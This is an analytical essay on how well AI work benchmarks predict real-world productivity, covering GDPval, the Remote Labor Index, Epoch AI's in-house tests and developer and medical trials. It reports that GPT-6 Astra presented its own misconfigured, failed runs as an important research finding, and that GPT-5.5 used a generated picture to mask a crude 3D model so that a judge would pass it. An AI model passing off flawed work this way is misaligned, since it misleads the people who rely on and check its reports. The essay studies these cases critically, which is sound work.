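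ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, which is the best remedy available, though it means paying for two sets of runs. The Provider Adapter is the setup closest to how many people use the model, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it carries forward reasoning that the testers cannot read. In the Standard harness, they can read Astra's notes and see that it had invented a shorthand for the position and rules of each game.

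### Tasks that a model is not allowed to do

Developers often add a *safety classifier* to a model, a program meant to block dangerous requests or answers. It cannot always distinguish an attacker from a security engineer, since both may ask how to break into a server. Kan and colleagues report that classifiers sometimes blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowered the overall GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

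A score can understate a model's ability when a classifier blocks some of the tasks. Suppose one model is blocked from 40% of the cybersecurity tasks, attempts the other 60%, and completes a fifth of those, for a score of 12%. Another model attempts all the tasks and completes 15%. The first model may well be more capable, although the blocked tasks could have been harder than the rest. That hidden ability matters for judging how dangerous a model might become, because a classifier can be switched off and people look for ways around it.

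The second model is more useful to a security company with a deadline. Kan and colleagues take this view when they call Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available cybersecurity model by a meaningful margin. They likewise suspect that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in biology because its classifiers were weaker.

When a filter blocks some of a benchmark's tasks and lowers a model's score, that score is useful only to customers who are subject to the same filter. If the developer relaxes the rules for hospitals or security firms it has vetted, the published score will be too low for them. The developer can also change the filter at any time, which will move the score by several points with no change in the model's ability.

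A ranking that counts every task blocked by a safety filter as a failure also rewards developers for weak safeguards. GDPx's second ranking leaves out the affected fields, which removes that reward but also removes all evidence about work in those fields. Publishing the share of tasks blocked alongside the success rate on the rest would be more informative. To measure what a model could do on the blocked tasks, the developer would have to turn off the filter for the testers, and only people the developer trusted with that access could repeat the test.

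## From a passed task to time and money saved

When OpenAI released GDPval, Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that leading models could complete its tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That ratio compares a model's running time with an expert's working time. It leaves out the time a person spends reviewing the result and doing further work if it isn't good enough. In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues add this time, and GPT-5's speed advantage falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.

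### One attempt, then do it yourself

In their calculation, an expert gives the task to a model, reviews what comes back and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert spends on review, and *H* is the time the expert would need without AI. The win rate, *w*, stands in for the chance that the draft is good enough. The expert spends *M* + *R* on every task, and *H* only on those where the draft fails.

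For the 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. In 2025, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves the expert about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours, a speedup of 1.12 times.

The saving in money is similar. The expert's own work costs $361 per task, the review costs $86, and GPT-5's attempt costs less than a dollar. Including review and repairs, the expected cost with the model is about $307, so the expert working alone costs 1.18 times as much. Without review or repairs, the ratio would be 474.

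Trying the model first saves time only if the time it is expected to save the expert, *w* × *H*, is more than *M* + *R*. With these figures, the win rate has to be above 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so trying it first would have taken an expert longer, on average, than doing the task without it.

Even if every draft passed, each task would still take 113.5 minutes, so the work could not go more than about 3.6 times faster unless review got quicker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

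### Asking for another draft

An expert who rejects the first draft can ask for a second. That happens with probability 1 − *w*, a third attempt happens with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on. The expert does the task by hand only if all *n* attempts fail. Adding these up gives

*T*ₙ = (*M* + *R*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ) ÷ *w* + (1 − *w*)ⁿ × *H*

With GPT-5, allowing two attempts reduces the expected time to 333 minutes, a speedup of 1.21 times. With no limit on attempts, the last term disappears and the expected time is (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39 times.

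These gains depend on every new attempt having the same 39% chance of success. Suppose instead that GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and never on the others. One attempt still gives a speedup of 1.12, but trying again after a failure only adds another review, and the expected time rises to 429 minutes, longer than working without AI. The real result is probably between these two cases. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the gains, because an expert would improve the instructions after a bad draft and review the next one faster.

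### The same sum with stronger models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives two rates that could serve as *w*. Graders judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, but clearly better in only 49.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the share of drafts rated better, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is closer to the win-or-tie rate for that model in OpenAI's later announcement (38.8%) than to the clear-win rate (35.5%). Counting ties makes more sense here, since experts don't need to redo a draft that is as good as their own.

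GPT-5.2 was also slower than GPT-5. OpenAI says it works at more than 11 times an expert's speed, so a 404-minute task could take it up to 37 minutes. The table uses 37 minutes for GPT-5.2 and, by assumption, for GPT-5.5, and keeps review time at 109 minutes.

| Model | Share of drafts accepted | Gain with one attempt | Gain with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
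| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, clear wins only | 49.8% | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2, wins and ties | 70.9% | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.5, wins and ties | 84.9% | 1.95 | 2.35 |

So GPT-5.5 roughly halves the time. If it ran as fast as GPT-5, or if the expert did something else while waiting, the gain from one attempt would be about 2.3. Newer models may well do better, but OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't include a win-or-tie rate to put into the formula.

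A higher win rate can't raise the gain much further. If all of GPT-5.5's drafts passed, the gain would rise from 1.95 to 2.8. Halving the review time would raise it to 2.7 even if the drafts didn't improve.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions. *Management as AI superpower*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, includes that time in a rougher version of the same calculation. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a 72% chance of success, Mollick estimates a saving of three hours. The saving would be four hours without the time for instructions and waiting. For GPT-5, spending 44 minutes on extra instructions would cancel the saving, while for GPT-5.5 it would take more than three hours of extra instructions to do so. Only the *extra* instructions count, since a manager would have to explain the job to a human colleague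 too.

### Reasons the gain could be larger or smaller

The harshest assumption is that an expert redoes the task whenever a draft loses. Most of GPT-5's losing drafts were usable, and experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If an office redid only those, it would keep 82% of all GPT-5's drafts, and the gain from one attempt would rise from 1.12 times to 2.2 times. Some of the work it sent out would be weaker than what its own staff could have produced, which may be fine for an internal memo but not for a pitch to a new client.

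Bad drafts can also be worth repairing. Fixing one wrong total in a report takes far less than the seven hours needed to redo it. Lijo finds that GPT-5's gain could be anywhere from 1.12, if a repair takes as long as redoing the task, to 3.56, if it takes no time. If a repair took a quarter of the original time on average, the gain would be 2.3.

Human work also needs review. Suppose a manager spends 109 minutes reviewing every deliverable, whoever made it. The expert's version then takes 513 minutes. The GPT-5 route takes 426 minutes, including a second review for the 61% of tasks that the expert redoes, and the gain rises to 1.20.

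Differences in task length, by contrast, reduce the gain. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the drafts that fail tend to be the ones that take longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and GPT-5 wins 49% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 29%. The average length and win rate are the same as before, but the gain shrinks from 1.12 to 1.04.

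However, people can choose which tasks to give the model. Each task has its own break-even win rate, (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*. Mollick gives the example of a job that takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check, which is worth delegating only if the model is very likely to succeed. A ten-hour job can justify several hours of prompting and checking. Someone who has learned which tasks a model handles well will save more than the average suggests.

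### How long checking takes, and what it misses

The 109 minutes come from software that recorded how long graders spent the first time they graded each task. They were reading the request and files from scratch and comparing at least two deliverables. A manager who already knows the case should be faster, and faster still by the tenth similar report. But the graders could check the model's version against a finished human one, which a manager doesn't have, so they knew where to look if the totals differed.

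Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer were instead right 82% of the time, as the agreement between GDPval's graders suggests, the reviewer would accept 43% of GPT-5's drafts, and about a quarter of those would be worse than the expert's own work. Yet the measured gain in speed would rise from 1.12 to 1.17, because the reviewer would redo fewer tasks.

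Lijo argues that studies of AI and productivity should therefore report the extra errors in the finished work alongside the time saved. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives what Lijo calls the *break-even defect cost*, the time needed to fix each error at which the tool stops saving time overall. In one experiment, consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were right 60% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those without GPT-4. The tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to fix (11.5 ÷ 0.245). GPT-4 is old, and a better model would make fewer mistakes, but consultants could still fail to catch the ones it made.

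A better model may not make the finished work more accurate. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Lijo shows that it is worth checking until the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 0.85%. At that point, another minute of checking has a one in five chance of finding the error if it exists, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The expected saving is therefore 0.2 × 0.0085 × 590, or about one minute, which is the same as the time spent. Reaching that point takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. Either way, 0.85% of the finished work is wrong, so the better model has saved only time. The exact result depends on errors being equally easy to find throughout the search, which is unlikely in a long contract.

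It also depends on the reviewer knowing how often the model errs. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected the figure every time it looked at a line that exposed the mistake, so errors got through only because it checked too little. This was an AI reviewer with the costs of checking written into its instructions, and people may behave differently. But a benchmark score of 85% could also lead a busy manager to check too little.

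Some errors are hard to find even when a reviewer looks for them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. The missing deadline in Anna's tax advice was also an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also take up an expert's time.

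AI reviewers could still make human review much cheaper. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a system in which one part looks for specific errors in a solution and another decides whether those errors are real and serious, so experts see fewer bad solutions. If such a filter cost almost nothing and removed half of GPT-5's failed drafts but none of its good ones, the gain with unlimited attempts would rise from 1.39 to about 2.0.

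### Using the work unread

Skipping review saves the most money. An office that used GPT-5's drafts unread would save about $360 per task, nearly the whole cost of the expert. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how harmful the worst drafts are. Experts who rated GPT-5's losing deliverables called roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, that is about 1.8% of all its work, or one task in 55.

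At that rate, skipping review breaks even if a catastrophic error costs $20,000 on average ($360 ÷ 0.018). This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real office. The 3% is rough because the raters often disagreed with the original graders about which deliverable was better. The calculation also leaves out the cost of drafts that were bad but not catastrophic. If the expert had to redo each of those, the break-even cost would fall to about $17,000. If instead the experts themselves made a catastrophic error in one task out of 200, it would rise to about $28,000, because the calculation should count only the model's additional errors.

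The win rate does not show any of this, because it counts a plain-looking spreadsheet and a wrong diagnosis as one loss each. The average saving does not show it either. Over 1,000 tasks, the office saves $360,000 and has about 18 catastrophic errors. If 17 of them cost $5,000 each and the other leads to a $2 million lawsuit, the office loses more than $1.7 million overall. But an office that tries the model on only 20 tasks has about a 70% chance of seeing no catastrophic errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

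Whether it makes sense to use the drafts unread also varies between occupations with the same score. A concierge's worst mistake might cost a hotel a few hundred dollars, so skipping the review could make sense even at GPT-5's error rate, but a nurse's worst mistake could kill someone. A stronger model raises the break-even cost of a catastrophic error but doesn't remove this difference. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were also catastrophic, it would make such an error in about one task out of 220, and the break-even cost would be roughly $80,000.

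A firm that wants to stop checking a model's drafts needs evidence from its own kind of work. Lijo calculates that the firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of the model's drafts contain one. At 109 minutes per draft, that would take 16 weeks of full-time reviewing.

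## How scores compare with results in real work

Few firms will spend 16 weeks checking drafts before they rely on a model, so most have to use evidence collected by others. Some researchers give models jobs a client once paid for, or jobs their own colleagues do every week. Others compare people who work with AI to people who work without it, and some companies publish what happened when they used agents on a large project.

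### Jobs that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built mostly from work that freelancers had already done. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and paid them for samples of past projects. After review, the benchmark had 240 projects, including some from other sources. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

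In one brief, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, shown in a 3D model and in photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover.

Three human evaluators compare each of the agent's deliverables with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

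In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six accounted for $1,720 of the set's total cost of roughly $144,000. GPT-5 passed 1.7%.

GPT-5.5 later passed 6.3% of these projects, although OpenAI had reported that its win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 84.9%. Both figures are shares of deliverables that people judged at least as good as a professional's. Anyone who read the GDPval figure as the share of computer work that GPT-5.5 could do to a professional standard would have expected a result on these projects more than 13 times too high.

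Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the type of work. GDPval's deliverables are largely documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects include a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. An agent has to look at a kitchen design from several angles, or listen to a soundtrack, to know whether it has made a mistake. The agents in the first test did best on audio editing, simple image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

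The freelance projects don't represent all remote work either. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers excluded work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions probably make the automation rate higher than it would be for remote work in general. But the researchers also excluded back-end programming, which current models are good at, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on their platform.

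### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models in 2026. Anthropic added three more in November, when it launched Fable 5.2.

| When | Model | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Original set-up |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork software |
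| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | New set-up, up to $50 per project |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | New set-up, up to $50 per project |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | New set-up, up to $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | As Anthropic reported them |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort |

Part of the early rise came from a new harness, which gives each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a powerful graphics chip if the job needs one. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. Without results for the older models in the same harness, nobody can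 say how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% was due to better models.

The first test of Fable 5 was also incomplete, because US export controls interrupted it after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5 had passed 16.1% of those 218, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240, so the interruption made little difference.

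The judging may have become less reliable as the models improved. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance would produce about 95% agreement at a pass rate of 2.5%, and only about 52% at a pass rate of 41%. The original evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision. That is enough time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client requested, which did happen, but perhaps not enough to find a wrong dimension in a convincing floor plan. If evaluators miss more faults in better-looking work, the latest scores are somewhat too high.

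Replacing the evaluators with a model would make this worse. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge the work and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the rates from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch. The agent still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

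### What the rise says about older verdicts

Mazeika and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that AI systems were far from able to handle the demands of remote work on their own. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post in early 2026 that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy".

Both statements were reasonable about the models then available. But a reader who took them as a forecast would have been badly wrong about the benchmark's projects, because by November a model could do two-fifths of them.

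A score near zero shows that a model fails, but not by how much. The evaluators' written reasons gave a better idea of that. In the first round, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. An agent can fix many such faults by opening its own files before submitting them, without getting better at design. Poor quality, which is harder to fix, affected 45.6% of deliverables. The researchers also compared agents' deliverables with one another, and newer models generally did better, even though nearly all of their deliverables failed.

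Percentages also make the latest jump look more sudden than it was. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was nearly twice as large in percentage points as the rise from Manus to Fable 5. But the odds of success (passes divided by failures) improved not quite fourfold in the later step, compared with about sevenfold in the earlier one.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who reads 41.3% as a permanent limit. A claim that models cannot do some kind of work should state which model was tested and when, because in 2026 it may be out of date within six months.

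A high automation rate doesn't mean that a client saves money. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings as *autoflation*, the fall in the total cost of all the projects if each is done by the cheapest method that succeeds. Suppose freelancers charge $200 for each of ten projects, and an agent tries all ten at $50 each and succeeds at two. Using the agent for those two and freelancers for the other eight costs $1,700, a saving of 15%. But a client who didn't know in advance which two would work would pay $500 for the agent's attempts and $1,600 for freelancers. That comes to $2,100, which is $100 more than hiring freelancers for all ten.

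At Fable 5's limit of $150 per attempt, trying the agent first saves money on a project of the average price, $633, if it succeeds more than 24% of the time, not counting time spent checking its work. For a project of the median price, $200, the threshold is 75%. These thresholds are probably too high for Fable 5.2, because many attempts cost less than the limit and prices have since fallen.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fell as tasks got longer, and METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder. Freelance work is more varied. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet it can take minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that take a person hours. A client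 therefore can't use a 27-hour time horizon to predict whether a model will manage a three-hour animation.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In an early attempt, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart explain that for the larger test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task with no help from people.

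Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues set 100% as the score at which the group could safely hand a task over. None of the outputs reached it, and they say they would have rejected or sent back every one if an employee had submitted it.

They also warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, because the items the models met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

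A marker could still give credit for the experiment's design, data and written conclusion. But the main finding was an artefact, and a colleague who relied on it might have spent weeks on a difference that didn't exist. Only checking the text against the data would have missed the error, because the runs really had failed.

Fable 5.1's trouble with graphics was easier to see. Although it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a cluttered chart, while one of the group's designers made a clean and simple one.

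The researchers had planned to include a basic charting task, but removed it because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work, so the study's best evidence that a model is useful comes from a task excluded from the score. With equal weights and full marks for the chart, a twelve-task version would have averaged about 68% instead of 65%. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay at 65% while agents take over more and more of the work.

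The six models that fell short of the group's standard in Hong's November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the result to 17 November and notes that those two scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Days earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart had reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index. Its predecessor had scored 166 in October, though Epoch AI changed the statistical method in between.

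So even the best overall benchmark scores did not guarantee that a model would perform as well as an acceptable employee at a small research group. The standard is demanding, though. Managers also send back many first drafts by new employees, and the models had no chance to respond to comments. Eleven tasks at one organisation, marked to its own taste, are also a small sample of professional work. The results are better evidence of how models perform unsupervised than of how much time a researcher would save by starting from a model's draft.

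### Trials with people

A controlled trial can measure that saving directly. The best-known one is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

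The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers were also wrong, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

These developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from a model than a newcomer would, and they held its code to a high standard. In METR's later review of code that passed SWE-bench's tests, maintainers would likewise have rejected about half. The study included only sixteen developers, and the models are now very old. The gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were has held up better, so a survey in which staff report that AI saves them a fifth of their time is weak evidence that it does.

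METR began a follow-up in late 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect (from 38% less to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits).

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves half the time on ten of a developer's tasks and nothing on ten others of the same length, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer keeps eight of the first ten out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 8%. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will give it up for a random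 half of their work, so METR decided to change the trial's design.

A medical trial shows another way a good score can mislead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

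When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than people who relied on search engines or their own knowledge, and were no better than them at choosing where to seek help. Many users left out important details, and many conversations included a correct suggestion that the user failed to pick out from the others.

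All three models date from 2024, and a current one would probably ask better questions, so the trial no longer shows what AI can do for patients. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions and on conversations with simulated patients. Their most relevant finding here is that neither test predicted how well real users did. A language model playing a patient describes the symptoms more clearly than a worried person does.

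Professionals may benefit more from a similar model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

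A clinician had already recorded the details and could dismiss a bad warning, so the tool didn't depend on a patient to describe the case or recognise the right answer. Penda had also coached its staff in using the tool. OpenAI took part in the study, which is a reason for some caution, and patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Even so, the two medical studies suggest that who uses a model, and at what point, can matter more than a few points on a medical benchmark.

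Trials like these take months to run and publish, so better models have usually replaced the tested ones by the time results appear. Companies' own records are more current. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, so the increase wasn't only due to hiring better people.

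This is not a randomised trial. Employees may adopt a tool just when a busy project starts, and a fast-growing company would close more sales per person anyway. More code isn't necessarily more useful software, and Anthropic sells the agents being studied. But the study also found, less favourably for the product, that even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of agents instead, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. The time needed for checking therefore limits what a whole company can get from its agents.

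### Deployments that a benchmark would not have predicted

Some projects from 2026 suggest that scores can also understate what people get from a model. In July, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude helped move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The average was nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read that much code carefully, so the engineer had to rely on automated checks for most of it. A rewrite is unusually well suited to automated checking, because the old program shows what the new one should do in any situation that someone thinks to test.

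GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and that the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Developers in METR's trial misjudged how much time AI saved them, so this estimate may be too high, but an error of a few months would still leave a large saving.

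Mathematical work is even easier to check. The prerelease work that Anthropic lists for its newest models includes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formal proof is written so that a program can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the right theorem, but they don't need to read the proof.

A benchmark that gives a model one attempt and no supervisor would not have predicted these results. If an agent has a 20% chance of getting a component right on each attempt, 20 attempts will produce at least one correct version about 99% of the time, provided the chance stays the same. If a program can reliably detect failures, the low success rate requires more computing time but little human attention. In tax advice or design, where an expert has to check each attempt, the same success rate might be worthless.

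These are successes that people chose to write about, and abandoned rewrites attract less attention. They show that such projects are possible, but not how often they succeed. Software companies are also well placed to do this kind of work, since they already have tests and staff who understand agents.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes results from work that is harder to check. Asked to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable 5.2 made a website covering 35 major works. Mollick thinks the site would have taken people months to make. Mollick and other AI systems found no major factual errors in it. But the first version was joyless, the next was too childish, and the model interpreted some poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It corrected each problem within minutes of being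 told about it, but had not identified any of them on its own.

In another of Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if business students had submitted it, but he ended the test before the model could try to run the business. Mollick chose both tests, and neither has a comparison group. They show how a model can save months of work and still need a few minutes of help from a knowledgeable person at the right moments. The first version of the course would have failed a test that allows no feedback.

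### Effects on the whole economy

If models did as much useful work as their scores suggest, the gains should eventually appear in national statistics. So far, most of the visible effect has come from building AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the investment was spent on imports, which add nothing to GDP. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

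Epoch AI argued in August that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit value created by chip designers that own no factories, chiefly Nvidia. This value also comes from making AI equipment, and neither estimate measures how much work people get done with a model.

Hong and colleagues attribute the lag to the gap between 65% and 100%. As long as a model's output may contain mistakes, a person has to review it and fix them. Once the model reliably meets the full standard, people hand the task over to it, as Epoch AI's staff did with basic charts. On this view, scores could rise for years with little effect on work, and then work could change rapidly as models meet the full standard on many tasks at about the same time.

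The explanation is persuasive for work that someone has to approve as a whole, but it is too strict in general, because drafts that need correcting can also save time. AI also helped with Bun's rewrite and in the Nairobi clinics, although neither case involved handing a job over to it completely.

Limited use would keep total time savings small even if models were excellent. Suppose work like the projects in the Remote Labor Index made up 5% of all working hours, and a model could do 41% of it. If employers used the model for a quarter of the work it could do, they would save about 0.5% of all hours (0.05 × 0.41 × 0.25), minus the time spent on checking and failed attempts. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in productivity. The lack of a clear effect on GDP is therefore weak evidence that models can't do the work, but good evidence that they aren't already doing most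 of it.

Freelance markets should react sooner, since clients can stop hiring for a project at any time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was moving between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it is still a good reason not to read a 41% automation rate as a forecast of 41% fewer freelance jobs. The index measures a fixed set of past projects, while clients can respond to cheaper work by asking for more of it or for something else.

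### Whether any work benchmark predicts results at work

Psychologists call a test *predictively valid* if its scores forecast a later outcome that matters, and they have studied this in hiring for decades. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put the average correlation between work-sample tests and later job performance at 0.33, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Work-sample tests are the closest human equivalent of a work benchmark, yet many people do better or worse at the job than their scores predicted.

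No work benchmark appears to have an equivalent result for AI models. The comparisons above are suggestive, but most compare one test with another. GPT-5.5's GDPval score did not predict how well it did on freelance projects, and the top scores on Epoch AI's index did not predict acceptable work at Epoch AI. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients once bought, but no client has to use the agent's version. The medical trial compared test scores with results for real users, and the scores did not predict those results, but the tests were exam questions and simulated chats, and the models were old.

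A proper study would have to compare several models in the same workplace over the same period. Nearly every benchmark score rose during 2026, as did the use of AI at work, so a benchmark could correlate with a company's output over time even if it measured nothing relevant. Comparing models used at the same time removes that problem. The researchers would record the scores before the study began so that nobody could later pick whichever benchmark fit the results.

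They would then assign jobs to models at random, because staff might otherwise give the hardest cases to the model they trusted most and make it look worse than its rivals. The outcome should include all the time people spend instructing the model and checking and fixing its work, as well as mistakes that surface later. An accounting firm might count the hours staff spend on each set of accounts and the corrections that clients or auditors demand over the following six months.

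The number of models matters as much as the number of jobs. With only six models, the correlation between benchmark score and workplace result would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 models, it would have to exceed 0.44, which is still higher than the average for work-sample tests of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model whose drafts pass 70% of the time and one whose drafts pass 60%, a study also needs about 350 jobs for each model.

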